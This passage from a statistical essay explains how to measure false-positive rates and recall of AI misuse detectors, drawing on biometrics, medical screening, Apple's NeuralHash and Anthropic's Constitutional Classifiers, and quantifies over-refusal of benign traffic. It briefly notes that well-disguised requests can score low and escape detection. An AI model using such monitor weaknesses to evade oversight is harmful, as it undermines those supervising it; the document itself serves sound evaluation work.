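The scale σ sets how far the scores typically spread above the cut-off, and the shape ξ sets how the curve falls. When ξ = 0, the formula becomes q × e^(−y/σ), so the share falls by the same factor with each additional unit of score. When ξ is positive, the share falls more slowly, and when ξ is negative, it reaches zero at a maximum possible score.

Suppose that 2% of the 10,000 benign examples, or 200, score above the cut-off, and that the scale is 1. The estimated false-positive rate then depends on the shape and on how far above the cut-off the threshold lies:

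| Shape ξ | Threshold 5 units above the cut-off | Threshold 10 units above the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.002% | 0 |
| 0 | 0.013% | 0.00009% |
| 0.2 | 0.06% | 0.008% |

Two hundred scores don't determine the shape well enough to choose between neighbouring rows. If the true shape is 0, its estimate has a standard error of about 1/√200, or 0.07, so an estimate of −0.1 could easily arise by chance. Allowing for errors in both scale and shape, the 95% interval for the rate at five units runs from roughly 0.003% to 0.04%. Counting does only somewhat worse there. The most likely count at that rate is one false flag in 10,000, which gives an exact interval from 0.0003% to 0.056%. The model is more useful at ten units, where the developer would almost certainly count no false flags. But changing the shape from 0 to 0.2 there multiplies the estimated rate by about 90, and a shape of −0.1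 implies that false positives are impossible.

Biometrics has had an international standard for this kind of extrapolation since July 2024. ISO/IEC's *Biometric performance estimation methodologies using statistical models* (2024), numbered 5152, is for testers who can't recruit enough people to count false matches. Measuring a rate of 1 in a million by the rule of 30 typically takes several thousand people. With the generalized Pareto model, a tester instead proceeds as follows:

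1. Fit the model at many different cut-offs and plot the resulting shape against the cut-off. Choose a cut-off near the lower end of the range in which the shape is stable, which keeps as many scores as possible without including ordinary ones.
2. Estimate the scale and shape by maximum likelihood, which means finding the values that make the observed scores most probable.
3. Compare the observed scores with those the model predicts on a quantile-quantile (Q-Q) plot. If the model fits, the points lie close to a diagonal line. If they don't, choose another cut-off.
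4. Use the observed distribution below the cut-off and the model above it, and read off the false match rate at the chosen threshold. Report it with the cut-off, the scale, the shape and an upper 95% confidence limit.

The standard also includes a second model, which divides the scores into blocks and uses only the highest few from each, typically one to five. It excludes searches of one person against a whole database and login transactions with several attempts. The closest equivalent for a misuse detector is therefore the rate per exchange, not per session.

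The method needs continuous scores. A probe's output is suitable, although scores between 0 and 1 bunch up near 1, so the unbounded scores that the probe computes first are easier to model. Whole-number grades from a language model have too many ties to fit well.

#### How well extrapolation has worked

Most of the published tests are less demanding than the intended use. The ISO/IEC standard includes an annex of examples from several kinds of biometric data, meant to show that the method is valid. *Extreme Binary Classification* (2026) applies the same theory to false negatives. In its simulations, thresholds based on the fitted tail met the intended limit with as few as 25 positive examples if the cut-off was at the 90th percentile or higher. But the simulated scores came from an exponential distribution and from a generalized Pareto distribution with a shape of almost exactly 0, so the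 model was correct by construction.

In *Extrapolating False Alarm Rates in Automatic Speaker Verification*, Sholokhov, Kinnunen and colleagues (2020) used real speech data to estimate how often a speaker-recognition system would accept an impostor who had picked the closest voice out of a large population. They modelled how the scores for different pairs of speakers arise, rather than fitting a Pareto tail. Their earlier model, which assumed normally distributed scores for each pair, substantially overestimated false alarms, especially at high thresholds. They trained the new model on populations of fewer than 660 impostors and checked it on populations of 660 to 999. They then extended the curve to 100,000 impostors, where a system that accepts 1% of random impostors might accept about half of the closest ones. That population is about a hundred times larger than any in their data, and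 the check tested only a 1.5-fold extrapolation.

Fixing the shape in advance can also produce misleading estimates, even when the distribution is smooth. For normally distributed scores, the theoretical shape is 0 at extremely high cut-offs. But fitting a shape-0 curve to the top 2% of such scores would give an estimated false-positive rate of 0.005% at a threshold where the true rate is 0.001%. Estimating the shape from the data would reduce this error but widen the interval.

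A more serious objection is that the rarest false positives may have a different cause from the scores used to fit the curve. Neumann (2019), in *Defence Against the Modern Arts*, raises this objection to FRStat, a fingerprint tool that the US Defense Forensic Science Center built to estimate the risk that an examiner wrongly attributes a print to someone. For each number of matching features, the tool fits a curve to 2,000 scores from about 100 pairs of prints from different people, then extends the curve beyond the observed scores. As Neumann reads the tool's description, its developers paired those prints at random. But examiners use the tool only after concluding that two prints match, so the relevant errors involve prints from different people that are unusually similar. Neumann argues that the developers should have fitted the curve to pairs like these.

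A misuse detector could fail in the same way. Suppose that 0.02% of benign conversations come from toxicologists and others whose work closely resembles misuse, and that all of these score above a threshold ten units beyond the cut-off. The remaining conversations follow the curve with a shape of 0. The true false-positive rate at that threshold is then 0.02%, more than 200 times the 0.00009% that the curve predicts for the rest. A test set of 10,000 contains two of the unusual conversations on average, but 14% of such sets contain none, and then nothing in the data reveals the problem. If one or two are present, they raise the fitted shape somewhat, but on the Q-Q plot they appear only as one or two stray points at the top. According to the standard, the highest few scores tend to stray from the line anyway, so a tester could reasonably ignore them.

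An ISO/IEC standard addresses a similar problem in biometrics, where twins and siblings can produce a small second peak among the highest scores. According to the standard, extrapolation still works and reflects the higher probability of high scores. If the peak is too large to ignore, the tester may split the data by kinship, occupation or other characteristics and extrapolate for each group separately. This helps when the tester knows which groups matter and has enough people from each. A developer could likewise fit the tail of the score distribution separately for chemistry, computer security and everyday conversations, but not for a group missing from the test set.

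Tail models are therefore most useful for judging how far ordinary benign traffic is from the threshold. An extrapolated rate is weak support for a safety claim unless the developer has fitted the tail model to a small part of a large data set and checked its prediction against the rest.

### Labelling the flags

An operator with live traffic has plenty of conversations and is short only of labels. Suppose a detector runs on 10 million conversations and flags 5,000 of them. Every false positive is among those 5,000, so labelling a random 500 of them is enough to estimate the false-positive rate. If 450 of the 500 turn out to be benign, the estimate is

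(5,000 × 450/500) / 10,000,000 = 0.045%.

The 95% interval for the benign share of the flags is 87% to 92%, which puts the false-positive rate between 0.044% and 0.046%. Strictly, the denominator should include only benign conversations, but if one conversation in a thousand were misuse, excluding those would change the estimate by only a thousandth of its value. Reviewers labelling random conversations would have to read about 67,000 to find 30 false positives.

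The operator can put an upper limit on the detector's false-positive rate on this traffic without labelling anything. The detector flagged 0.05% of the traffic, so as long as misuse is rare, the rate can't be noticeably above 0.05%.

This method makes no assumption about how the scores are distributed, but it requires a random sample of flags. Review teams usually start with the highest scores, where misuse is probably most common, and a sample of only those flags would make the false-positive rate look too low. The method also requires correct labels. If a few users cause most of the flags, the interval is too narrow for predicting the rate in future traffic. The estimate applies only to the threshold in use and to stricter ones. To evaluate a more lenient threshold, the operator has to record the conversations it would have flagged and sample from those as well.

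### Why recall is harder

The operator can learn little about recall from the same 500 labels. They can be used to estimate that the detector caught about 500 cases of misuse, but the cases it missed are among the 9,995,000 unflagged conversations. The flags would look the same whether the detector missed 100 cases, for a recall of 83%, or 5,000, for a recall of 9%.

Estimating recall by labelling random unflagged conversations is rarely practical. If reviewers read 3,000 and find no misuse, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.1% on the misuse rate, which still allows about 10,000 missed cases and a recall below 5%. To show that recall is at least 80%, they would have to read about 240,000 unflagged conversations without finding any misuse.

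Stratified sampling makes better use of the labels. The operator divides the unflagged conversations into groups, or strata, by how suspicious they are, and labels a larger share of the suspicious ones. Each labelled conversation then counts for all those it represents. If πᵢ is the probability that conversation i enters the sample, and yᵢ is 1 for misuse and 0 otherwise, the estimated number of missed cases is

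M = Σ yᵢ/πᵢ,

summed over the labelled conversations. Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. It is correct on average whatever the groups are, provided that the operator knows every πᵢ and none is zero. In importance sampling, the operator uses the same formula but gives each conversation its own probability, which increases with its score.

In the following example, reviewers label 1,000 conversations from each of three groups:

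| Detector score | Unflagged conversations | Misuse found in 1,000 labels | Weight (1/π) | Estimated missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 20,000 | 10 | 20 | 200 |
| Intermediate | 475,000 | 1 | 475 | 475 |
| Low | 9,500,000 | 0 | 9,500 | 0 |

The estimate is 675 missed cases, which gives a recall of 500/1,175, or 43%. A simple random sample of 3,000 would probably have contained none of those cases. But one case of misuse among the 1,000 labels from the low-scoring group would have added 9,500 missed cases to the estimate and reduced recall to about 5%. Even with none found, the upper limit for that group alone is 28,500 missed cases. The operator would need 57,000 labels from that group, all benign, to bring the limit down to 500.

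The 43% estimate thus relies on misuse seldom getting a low score. That is doubtful if the groups are based on the detector's own score, because a well-disguised request may score as low as a request for a recipe. Groups based on other evidence, such as a different detector, user reports or links to banned accounts, are more likely to reveal misuse that the detector misses. Because of these difficulties, developers mostly measure recall on recorded or constructed misuse.

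*AMLworld-Compact* (Nitarach, Ngampornsukswadi and colleagues, 2026) uses a sample of synthetic bank transactions to evaluate language models as detectors of money laundering without running them on more than a million transactions. From a test set of 1,015,669, it keeps all 1,251 illicit transactions and samples 2,502 benign ones. The sample includes all the benign transactions that existing detectors scored as most suspicious. Each of the other benign transactions in the sample is weighted by 1/π, where π is its probability of being selected. Without the weights, a detector that flags everything appears to have a precision (the share of flags that are correct) of 33.3%. With them, its precision is 0.12%, the same as on the full set.

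Nitarach and colleagues then formed the groups with one type of detector and evaluated a different type. The typical error in F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, was at most 2.6 percentage points, compared with 4.4 to 7.4 points when they sampled benign transactions uniformly. Both types were based on decision trees and used the same input features, so they probably rated similar transactions as suspicious. The 95% intervals were 27 to 55 points wide. In the sample from the 1,015,669 transactions, each benign transaction outside the most suspicious group represented about 470 others on average, so an interval has to allow for false flags that the sample happened to miss. They measured recall exactly, but only because they already knew every illicit transaction and kept them all, which an operator of a misuse detector can't do without a complete list of misuse.

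### Multiplying the error rates of several checks

If two checks each flag 1% of benign conversations and their errors are independent, both will flag the same benign conversation only 0.01% of the time. A developer can establish each 1% with a few thousand examples and, by multiplying, claim a rate that would take a far larger test to confirm. In general, the share of benign conversations that both checks flag is

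p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two false-positive rates and r is the correlation between the errors. With r = 0.1, the combined rate is 0.11%, eleven times the product. With r = 0.3, it is 0.31%. Without any knowledge of the correlation, the developer can be sure only that the combined rate is no higher than the lower of the two, here 1%.

The best-known claim of this kind concerned a system Apple announced in August 2021 to detect known child sexual abuse images uploaded to iCloud Photos. The system would compute a perceptual hash of each photo, a short code designed to stay the same when someone resizes or compresses the image, and compare it with the hashes of known abuse images. Apple could decrypt low-resolution versions of the matching photos only after an account passed a threshold, initially 30 matches. A second hash would then check them, and human reviewers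 would make the final decision.

In its *Security Threat Model Review*, Apple (2021) reported testing the hash, called NeuralHash, on 100 million photographs that showed no abuse. Three falsely matched the database, which gives a 95% interval for the false-match rate of 0.6 to 8.8 per 100 million. For its calculation, Apple assumed a rate of 1 in a million and described the safety margin as two orders of magnitude, although the assumed rate is only 33 times the measured one. It then chose the threshold so that the chance of wrongly flagging any given account would be below one in a trillion, even for a photo library larger than any that existed.

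Educated Guesswork's *More on Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning* considers this procedure fairly reasonable for accidental matches but not for deliberate attacks. It also points out that the assumed library size can be calculated from the published figures. If false matches are independent, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and a one-in-a-trillion chance of 30 or more requires an average of about six. At a false-match rate of 1 in a million per photo, the library would have to contain about six million photos. The calculated chance would be far smaller for ordinary libraries.

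A test of 100 million photos cannot confirm a rate of one in a trillion accounts. That rate depends on the assumed rate per photo and on independence between photos, and critics questioned both. Open Privacy's *Revisiting First Impressions* objected that Apple had not described the 100 million photos or given the size of the database, even though a larger database offers more chances for a false match. Apple's only test on a specified kind of image used about 500,000 pornographic pictures and produced no false matches. By the rule of three, the upper limit from that test is 6 in a million, six times Apple's stated worst-case rate.

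Independence between photos is even less plausible. *NeuralHash Implementation and Collision* (2021) quotes the researcher Sarah Jamie Lewis, who pointed out that phones take bursts of nearly identical pictures. Apple's system removed duplicates, but pictures in a burst differ slightly, so one scene could produce several false matches. As an extreme case, suppose that the library of six million photos consists of 600,000 bursts of ten, and that all ten pictures in a burst match or none do. The rate per photo is still 1 in a million, but three matching bursts are now enough to reach 30 matches, and the chance of that is about 2% rather than one in a trillion.

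Later evidence suggests that false matches also depend on what people photograph. In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel ran NeuralHash on 202,599 celebrity face photographs and found 12 pairs of different pictures with identical hashes, but found none in an equally large set of images without people. For faces, many bits of the hash tended to take the same value or vary together, so the 96-bit hash distinguished far fewer images than 96 bits could. Apple told them that it had reproduced all their results.

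The published false-positive rate of 0.01% for the celebrity portraits isn't comparable with Apple's figures, because it is the share of portraits that match any other portrait in the set and so grows with the size of the set. Twelve matching pairs out of about 20 billion is a rate of roughly 1 in 1.7 billion per comparison. If a user's portraits matched database images at that rate, a database of about 1,700 images would be enough to produce the assumed rate of 1 in a million per photo. Real abuse images probably resemble ordinary portraits less than celebrity portraits resemble each other, and Apple's three matches in 100 million suggest that the average rate was far lower. But an account full of portraits could have a much higher rate than average, which a calculation based on the average wouldn't reflect.

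Apple's second hash may also share errors with the first, NeuralHash, although Apple called it independent. It was meant to catch images altered to fool NeuralHash. Both hashes were designed to give similar-looking images the same code, so an innocent photo that closely resembles one in the database might match under both. Calculating the combined error rate requires the second hash's error rate on photos that had already fooled the first, which Apple didn't publish. Human review would have been a further safeguard, but Apple didn't count it towards the one-in-a-trillion figure.

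The system never ran, so its false-positive rate in use is unknown. Apple paused the plan within a month and dropped it in December 2022, according to TidBITS's *Apple Explains Pullback from CSAM Photo-Scanning* (2023). In an August 2023 letter, reprinted in Pitz's *Apple begründet Aus für automatischen Foto-Scan*, the company said its main reasons were security and privacy. It feared that scanning would give data thieves new openings and lead to demands to search for other content. It also mentioned innocent parents whom other companies' scanning had flagged for sharing ordinary pictures of their babies, but it didn't withdraw its own error estimate.

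Many AI monitors also work in stages, where a probe that uses little compute passes suspicious exchanges to a more accurate classifier. The two stages' errors are likely to be correlated, because a benign question about nerve agents can trigger both. The developer can calculate the combined false-positive rate without guessing how strong the correlation is, because it always equals the first stage's rate multiplied by the second stage's rate on the benign exchanges that the first stage flagged. Suppose each stage flags 1% of all benign exchanges, but the second flags 100 out of 500 of those that the first flagged. The combined rate is 1% × 20%, or 0.2%, which is twenty times the product of the two separate rates. With those 500 labelled examples, the developer can estimate that the second stage's rate on flagged benign exchanges is between 17% and 24%.

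## When the benign label is uncertain

A measured false-positive rate can be no more accurate than the labels on the benign examples. If 1 in 1,000 of those examples is really misuse, a perfect detector will flag it, and its measured FPR will be 0.1%, twice the 0.05% that operators report from live traffic. In general, if a share e of the benign set is really misuse,

measured FPR = (1 − e) × true FPR + e × recall.

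Label errors therefore raise the measured FPR most for detectors with high recall. With e = 0.1%, a detector with 90% recall and a true FPR of 0.02% has a measured FPR of 0.11%. One with 30% recall and a true FPR of 0.05% has a measured FPR of 0.08%. A tester who trusted the labels would prefer the second detector, even though it has lower recall and a higher true FPR.

The same errors distort thresholds. Suppose a developer sets the threshold to flag 0.1% of real chat logs, and half of the flagged conversations are misuse. The true FPR is then about 0.05%, so the threshold is stricter than the developer intended, and recall is lower than it could be.

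If the FPR being measured is 0.05%, keeping label errors below a tenth of that rate allows at most one mislabelled example in 20,000. Mislabelled examples in the benign set can raise the measured FPR only if the detector flags them, so if it flags 11 of 10,000 benign examples, reviewers can reread those 11. They should read them mixed with unflagged examples and without seeing the detector's verdict, because seeing it influences their judgment. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which used an AI judge to check whether recommended items existed in a catalogue, acknowledges that its own labelling form had this flaw. Rereading flagged examples doesn't fix the opposite error, where labellers wrongly move difficult benign conversations to the misuse set, which makes the remaining benign set too easy and the measured FPR too low.

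### How biometrics and medicine establish the truth

Biometric testers use records to identify the person in each photograph, so two photographs with different identity numbers count as different people. Sometimes one person has two numbers. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) explain in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* that, in NIST's tests of face-search software, two photographs of such a person get a very high score and count as a false match, which sharply raises the miss rate at low false-positive rates. Twins and siblings have a similar effect, so a tester has to look at the highest-scoring pairs to separate wrong labels from real errors.

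How much wrong labels distort the measured false-positive rate depends on what counts as one test case. If 10 pairs among 10,000 identity numbers belong to the same person, only 10 of about 50 million comparisons have the wrong label. But a face search counts as one case, however many comparisons it involves. If 1 in 1,000 people who are supposedly absent from the database is in it under another number, a perfect system will have a measured false-positive rate of 0.1%. Wrong labels affect a misuse detector's measured rate as they do a face search's, because each conversation is one test case.

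NIST inspected missed matches in a face recognition test of frontal portraits, where the lowest miss rate was 0.038%, or 58 of 154,549 searches. Some of the misses came from clerical identity errors, profile views and pictures of objects other than faces, none of which belonged in the test. Removing such images lowered one algorithm's miss rate from 0.25% to 0.08% when it searched 12 million people with one recent photograph each. About two thirds of its apparent misses were due to faults in the test data. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) also lists corrections to some identity labels in a separate test of one-to-one matching. However, inspecting only the errors can make a system look too good, because wrong labels that favoured it go unnoticed.

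Cancer researchers have no such records, and they can't take biopsies from thousands of healthy people. They usually count someone as cancer-free if doctors find no cancer within about a year of the test. This rule also mislabels some people. If a test detects a slow-growing tumour that doctors don't find within that year, researchers count a correct result as a false positive.

*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans for blood clots that also relied partly on follow-up. Of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans, only 57 had an angiogram, the reference examination. For the other 74, the researchers relied on the absence of later signs of a clot. Using a better reference test for positive results than for negative ones makes both sensitivity and specificity look too high. An AI operator does much the same when it has experts read the flagged conversations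 and counts everything else as benign by default.

### Correcting for verification bias

When doctors examine mainly people who tested positive, error rates calculated from the examined group are wrong. This is verification bias. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example of 500 people screened for cancer with a scan:

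| Scan result | People | Biopsies | Cancers found | Estimated cancers among all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 100 × 50/75 = 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 400 × 5/40 = 50 |

Among the 115 people who had biopsies, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers (91%) and wrongly flagged 25 of 60 people without cancer (42%). The standard correction, by Begg and Greenes, assumes that among people with the same scan result, cancer is equally common in those who had a biopsy and those who didn't. It estimates that 117 people had cancer, of whom the scan flagged 67, and 383 did not, of whom it flagged 33. The corrected sensitivity is therefore 57%, and the corrected FPR is 9%.

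The distortion can be far larger for a misuse detector. In the previous section's example, 450 of 500 labelled flags were benign and the FPR was 0.045%. If reviewers had also read 3,000 unflagged conversations and found them all benign, the uncorrected FPR would have been 450/3,450, or 13%.

The corrected FPR is much more stable than the corrected sensitivity. If the 40 biopsies after normal scans had found no cancers instead of five, sensitivity would have risen from 57% to 100%, but the FPR would have fallen only from 9% to 8%. Cronin and Vickers found that corrected sensitivity was also unstable in a published study of a swab test for cervical cancer. It was 100%, but they calculate that a single missed case would have reduced it to 70%.

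The correction also assumes that only the test result affected who had a biopsy. This assumption fails if doctors biopsy people with normal scans because they have symptoms, or if reviewers read unflagged conversations because someone reported them. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, a paper on prostate cancer, describes a version of the correction for when several screening tests determine who has a biopsy. An operator would need that version if its reviewers read every conversation flagged by at least one of three detectors.

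### Nineteen extra refusals

Anthropic's two papers on Constitutional Classifiers report refusals and flags in live traffic, but these aren't necessarily false positives. In the 2025 paper, Sharma and colleagues compared Claude with and without classifiers for chemical weapons on 5,000 random conversations from Claude.ai. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. The paper gives normal 95% intervals, and Anthropic's February 2025 announcement describes the increase as not statistically significant.

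That description makes sense if the two refusal rates come from separate samples. Suppose Claude refused 150 conversations without the classifiers and 169 with them. The intervals would be 2.5% to 3.5% and 2.9% to 3.9%, and a difference at least this large would arise by chance 28% of the time. With separate samples, a rise of 0.38 points isn't significant if Claude alone refuses more than about 0.8% of conversations.

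But both versions apparently ran on the same 5,000 conversations, so the analysis should be paired. As with two detectors, only the conversations on which the versions differ count. A classifier can block Claude's answers but can't undo its refusals, so if both versions started from the same answers, all 19 differences went in one direction. The probability of that under McNemar's test is about 1 in 260,000. The increase would then be real, with a Wilson interval from 0.24% to 0.59%.

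If Claude instead wrote a new answer for each version, some refusals would have changed by chance. With 60 conversations refused only with the classifiers and 41 refused only without them, the net increase would again be 19, but the probability would be about 7%. A reader needs both counts to know which case applies. The lack of significance does not show that the increase is negligible in either case, since 0.38% is more than seven times the 0.05% reported for the newer system.

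An appendix to the 2025 paper reports a direct count of the additional refusals. On 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat, Claude alone refused 3.6%, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4% (Wilson interval about 2.4% to 4.7%). The main text describes these conversations as benign, but a language model selected them only for being about chemistry, so some of the additional blocks may have been correct. The same is possible for the 19 conversations from Claude.ai, although requests for help with chemical weapons are presumably much rarer than 1 in 263.

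### What 0.05% of live traffic means

For the 2026 paper, Cunningham and colleagues ran their newest system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. This was a shadow deployment, which means that the system recorded its flags without acting on them. It flagged 0.05% of queries. This is a flag rate, because it includes any misuse that the system caught. If π is the share of misuse in the traffic,

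flag rate = π × recall + (1 − π) × FPR.

The flag rate is therefore an upper limit on the FPR, as in the previous section, provided that the detector flags a larger share of misuse than of benign traffic. How far below that limit the FPR lies depends on the amount of misuse:

| Share of misuse in the traffic | FPR, if the flag rate is 0.05% and recall is 80% |
|---|---|
| None | 0.050% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.049% |
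| 1 in 10,000 | 0.042% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 0.010% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* presents its result as a refusal rate of 0.05% "on harmless queries". This figure is a fair upper limit, but treating it as an estimate assumes that almost none of the flagged queries were misuse. The limit also applies only to the traffic the system saw. If an older classifier had cut off some benign exchanges, or had driven away users whose work resembles misuse, the flag rate would be too low to serve as an upper limit for the traffic the system would face without the older classifier.

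The company also describes 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system, whose figure was 0.38%. But the paper's own comparison of systems lists 0.073% for the "last generation". The two papers together contain seven figures for live traffic, where CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:

| System | Misuse covered | Share of traffic refused or flagged |
|---|---|---|
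| 2025 prototype used for red-teaming | CBRN | about 44% |
| 2025 improved version | CBRN | about 1.74% |
| 2025 version for automated tests | chemical weapons | 0.38 points more than Claude alone |
| 2026 "last generation" | CBRN | 0.073% |
| 2026 single exchange classifier | CBRN | 0.038% |
| 2026 two-stage classifier | CBRN | 0.036% |
| 2026 production system, with probe | CBRN | 0.050% |

The 0.38% and 0.073% figures come from different systems with the same basic design, one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. For the 0.073% system, Cunningham and colleagues built their own version on different models and set its thresholds to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. For the 0.38% system, Sharma and colleagues had allowed a rise of up to 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn WildChat conversations and a false-positive rate of up to 5% on single-turn ones. The stricter thresholds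 probably explain much of the difference.

With 0.073% as the baseline, the newest system's drop is 32% instead of 87%, and it flags more traffic than either of the two systems in between. Even these comparisons are uncertain, because the paper's appendix describes the rates as coming from the first week after deployment, while the main text takes the 0.05% from a month of shadow deployment. The systems also protected different Claude models, so their users may have asked different things.

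### An AI judge as labeller

Expert labels are expensive, so developers often ask a language model to judge conversations instead. Suppose a developer wants to know what share θ of a supposedly benign test set is really misuse. The judge has sensitivity q₁ and specificity q₀, and it marks a share p of the set as misuse. Those marks include some real misuse and some mistakes:

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ).

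Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) both set out for AI judges:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

If the judge marks 0.05% of the set, and its sensitivity is 90% and its specificity 99%, the result is

(0.0005 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.99 + 0.90 − 1) = −0.0107,

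or about −1.1%. A negative share of misuse is impossible. A judge with 99% specificity should wrongly mark about 1% of benign conversations, so a total of 0.05% means that its specificity on this set must be much higher than 99%. The developer probably measured it on too few conversations, or on harder ones.

Published studies have had the same problem. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used an AI classifier to find similar comments in reviews of scientific papers. The classifier's specificity was 91 out of 94, so the correction is valid only if the classifier marks at least 3.2% of pairs as similar. Below that, the study sets the estimate to zero, which means only that the rate is too low for this classifier to measure. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the specificity for one catalogue was estimated from only three labels, and three of the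 four corrected rates were negative. The study kept the uncorrected rates as its main results.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak, because its denominator is close to zero. At very low rates, even a strong judge isn't enough, because the developer has to subtract the judge's false-positive rate and so must know it very precisely. If that rate is 0.1%, measuring it with a standard error of 0.01 percentage points takes about 100,000 benign conversations with human labels. Human reviewers could measure a misuse share of 0.05% directly, with the same standard error, by reading about 50,000 conversations.

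The developer also can't rely on the judge's errors to cancel out. In the catalogue study, a judge made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, which partly offset each other, so the overall rate was wrong by only four percentage points. But in a million conversations with 500 cases of misuse, a judge with 99% specificity makes about 10,000 false positives and at most 500 false negatives, too few to offset them.

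#### A valid test with an imperfect judge

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, turn the correction into a pass-or-fail test. Human reviewers label a small random sample, from which the tester estimates the judge's sensitivity q₁ and false-positive rate f. To show that the true rate is below a limit a, the tester first calculates the share that the judge would mark if the rate were exactly a:

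a′ = f + (q₁ − f) × a.

The test then subtracts a safety margin. For a 5% risk of wrongly passing, the margin is

1.645 × √(a′(1 − a′)/N + a²q₁(1 − q₁)/n₁ + (1 − a)²f(1 − f)/n₀),

where N is the number of cases the judge labels, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of positive and negative cases with human labels. The set passes if the judge marks a smaller share than a′ minus the margin. With few human labels the margin grows, so the test becomes stricter. The 5% risk is approximate, with an error that shrinks as the samples grow.

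In experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and harmful answers, the test kept wrong approvals near 5%. With a good judge, it also recognized acceptable systems more often than a test on the human labels alone. But the main illustration uses a limit of 25%, with 100 human labels and 10,000 from the judge. At a limit of 0.05%, adding the judge can make the test worse. Suppose a judge with 90% sensitivity and a false-positive rate of 0.1% labels a million conversations, and human reviewers have labelled 10,000 benign conversations and 100 cases of misuse. By the formula, a test set with no misuse would pass only about 40% of the time. If the 10,000 benign conversations were a random sample from that set, they would be enough on their own to pass it, because the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.03% on its rate of misuse.

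Feng and colleagues also derive the condition under which a judge reduces the number of human labels needed. If the true rate is 0.04%, the limit is 0.05% and the judge's sensitivity is 90%, the judge's false-positive rate must be below about 0.027%. They caution that their normal approximations may be imprecise for rare failures and suggest Clopper–Pearson limits as a possible improvement.

A rival method, prediction-powered inference, starts from the rate in the human sample and adjusts it:

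estimate = human rate + λ × (judge's rate on the large set − judge's rate on the human sample).

The tester chooses the weight λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. Feng and colleagues found that this method usually recognized acceptable systems more often than their own method did, especially with poor judges. But if the reviewers find no misuse in their sample, their labels are all the same and can't correlate with the judge's. The best estimate of λ is then zero, so the judge's labels have no effect on the result.

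An AI judge is more useful for labelling the flags, because misuse is much more common among them. Suppose a detector flags 0.05% of traffic and the judge marks 14% of those flags as misuse, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. After correcting for the judge's errors, the share of misuse is 0.09/0.85, or 10.6%, so the detector's FPR is 0.05% × 89.4%, or 0.045%. If the specificity were really 94%, the FPR would change by only about 1% of its value. The developer should measure the judge's specificity on benign conversations the detector flagged, since these are probably harder to judge than ordinary ones.

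### Cases the judge can't decide

Developers can make a test set look cleaner by dropping the cases on which the judge is unsure, but those are often the cases a detector gets wrong. Suppose the judge confidently labels 9,800 of 10,000 conversations as benign and is unsure about the other 200. The detector flags one of the 9,800 and eight of the 200. If the unsure cases are all benign, the FPR is 9/10,000, or 0.09%. Dropping them reduces the measured rate to about 0.01%. Dropping unclear cases of misuse is likely to raise the measured recall as well.

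Judges also refuse to grade some items, and these refusals aren't random. In Anthropic's public test of its classifiers in February 2025, an automated grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall but 10% of those for one of the eight questions. Anthropic estimated that rerunning the grader would have changed 0.26% of all outcomes. That error would be small in a measure of attack success, but it is about five times a false-positive rate of 0.05%.

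*Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure*, on breast cancer diagnosis, keeps "suspect" results as a third category alongside positive and negative, and extends the Begg–Greenes correction to include them. In that paper the test result is uncertain, whereas an unsure judge leaves the true label uncertain. A tester can still report the unsure cases separately in the same way. In the example, the FPR is between 0.01% and 0.09%, depending on how many of the unsure cases are benign. Reviewers can narrow that range by reading only the eight unsure cases that the detector flagged. If six are benign, there are seven false positives in all, and the FPR is 0.07% whatever the other 192 cases are.

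## Why a rate measured on one population fails on another

A detector's false-positive rate (FPR) depends on its threshold and on the population of benign cases, so it can change when only the population does. Suppose a detector flags 2% of benign toxicology questions and 0.01% of all other benign questions. On a test set with equal numbers of each, its FPR is about 1%. On traffic in which one benign question in a thousand is about toxicology, its FPR is about 0.012%. Both figures are correct, and a larger sample from either population would only narrow the confidence interval around that population's rate.

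Medical researchers call the resulting error "spectrum bias". If a study's patients mostly have advanced disease, the measured sensitivity will be too high for people with mild disease. If its controls are all healthy, the measured specificity may be too high for people with some other illness.

The size of the bias depends largely on the study's design. In a case-control study, researchers recruit known patients and known healthy people and test both groups. They can recruit as many patients as they need, but doctors will have found most of those patients' cancers because of symptoms. In a prospective screening study, researchers recruit people from the population they want to screen, test them all and wait to see who has cancer. Such a study needs tens of thousands of participants to find a few hundred cancers. Most test sets for AI monitors resemble case-control studies, since developers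 collect or write the misuse cases and take the benign ones from another source.

### Galleri, from known patients to the public

Galleri is a blood test for more than 50 types of cancer from the American company GRAIL. It measures methylation, a chemical marking on DNA, in fragments that tumours shed into the blood. Researchers have studied it in designs ranging from a case-control study to a randomized trial, so we can compare the same two figures across different populations.

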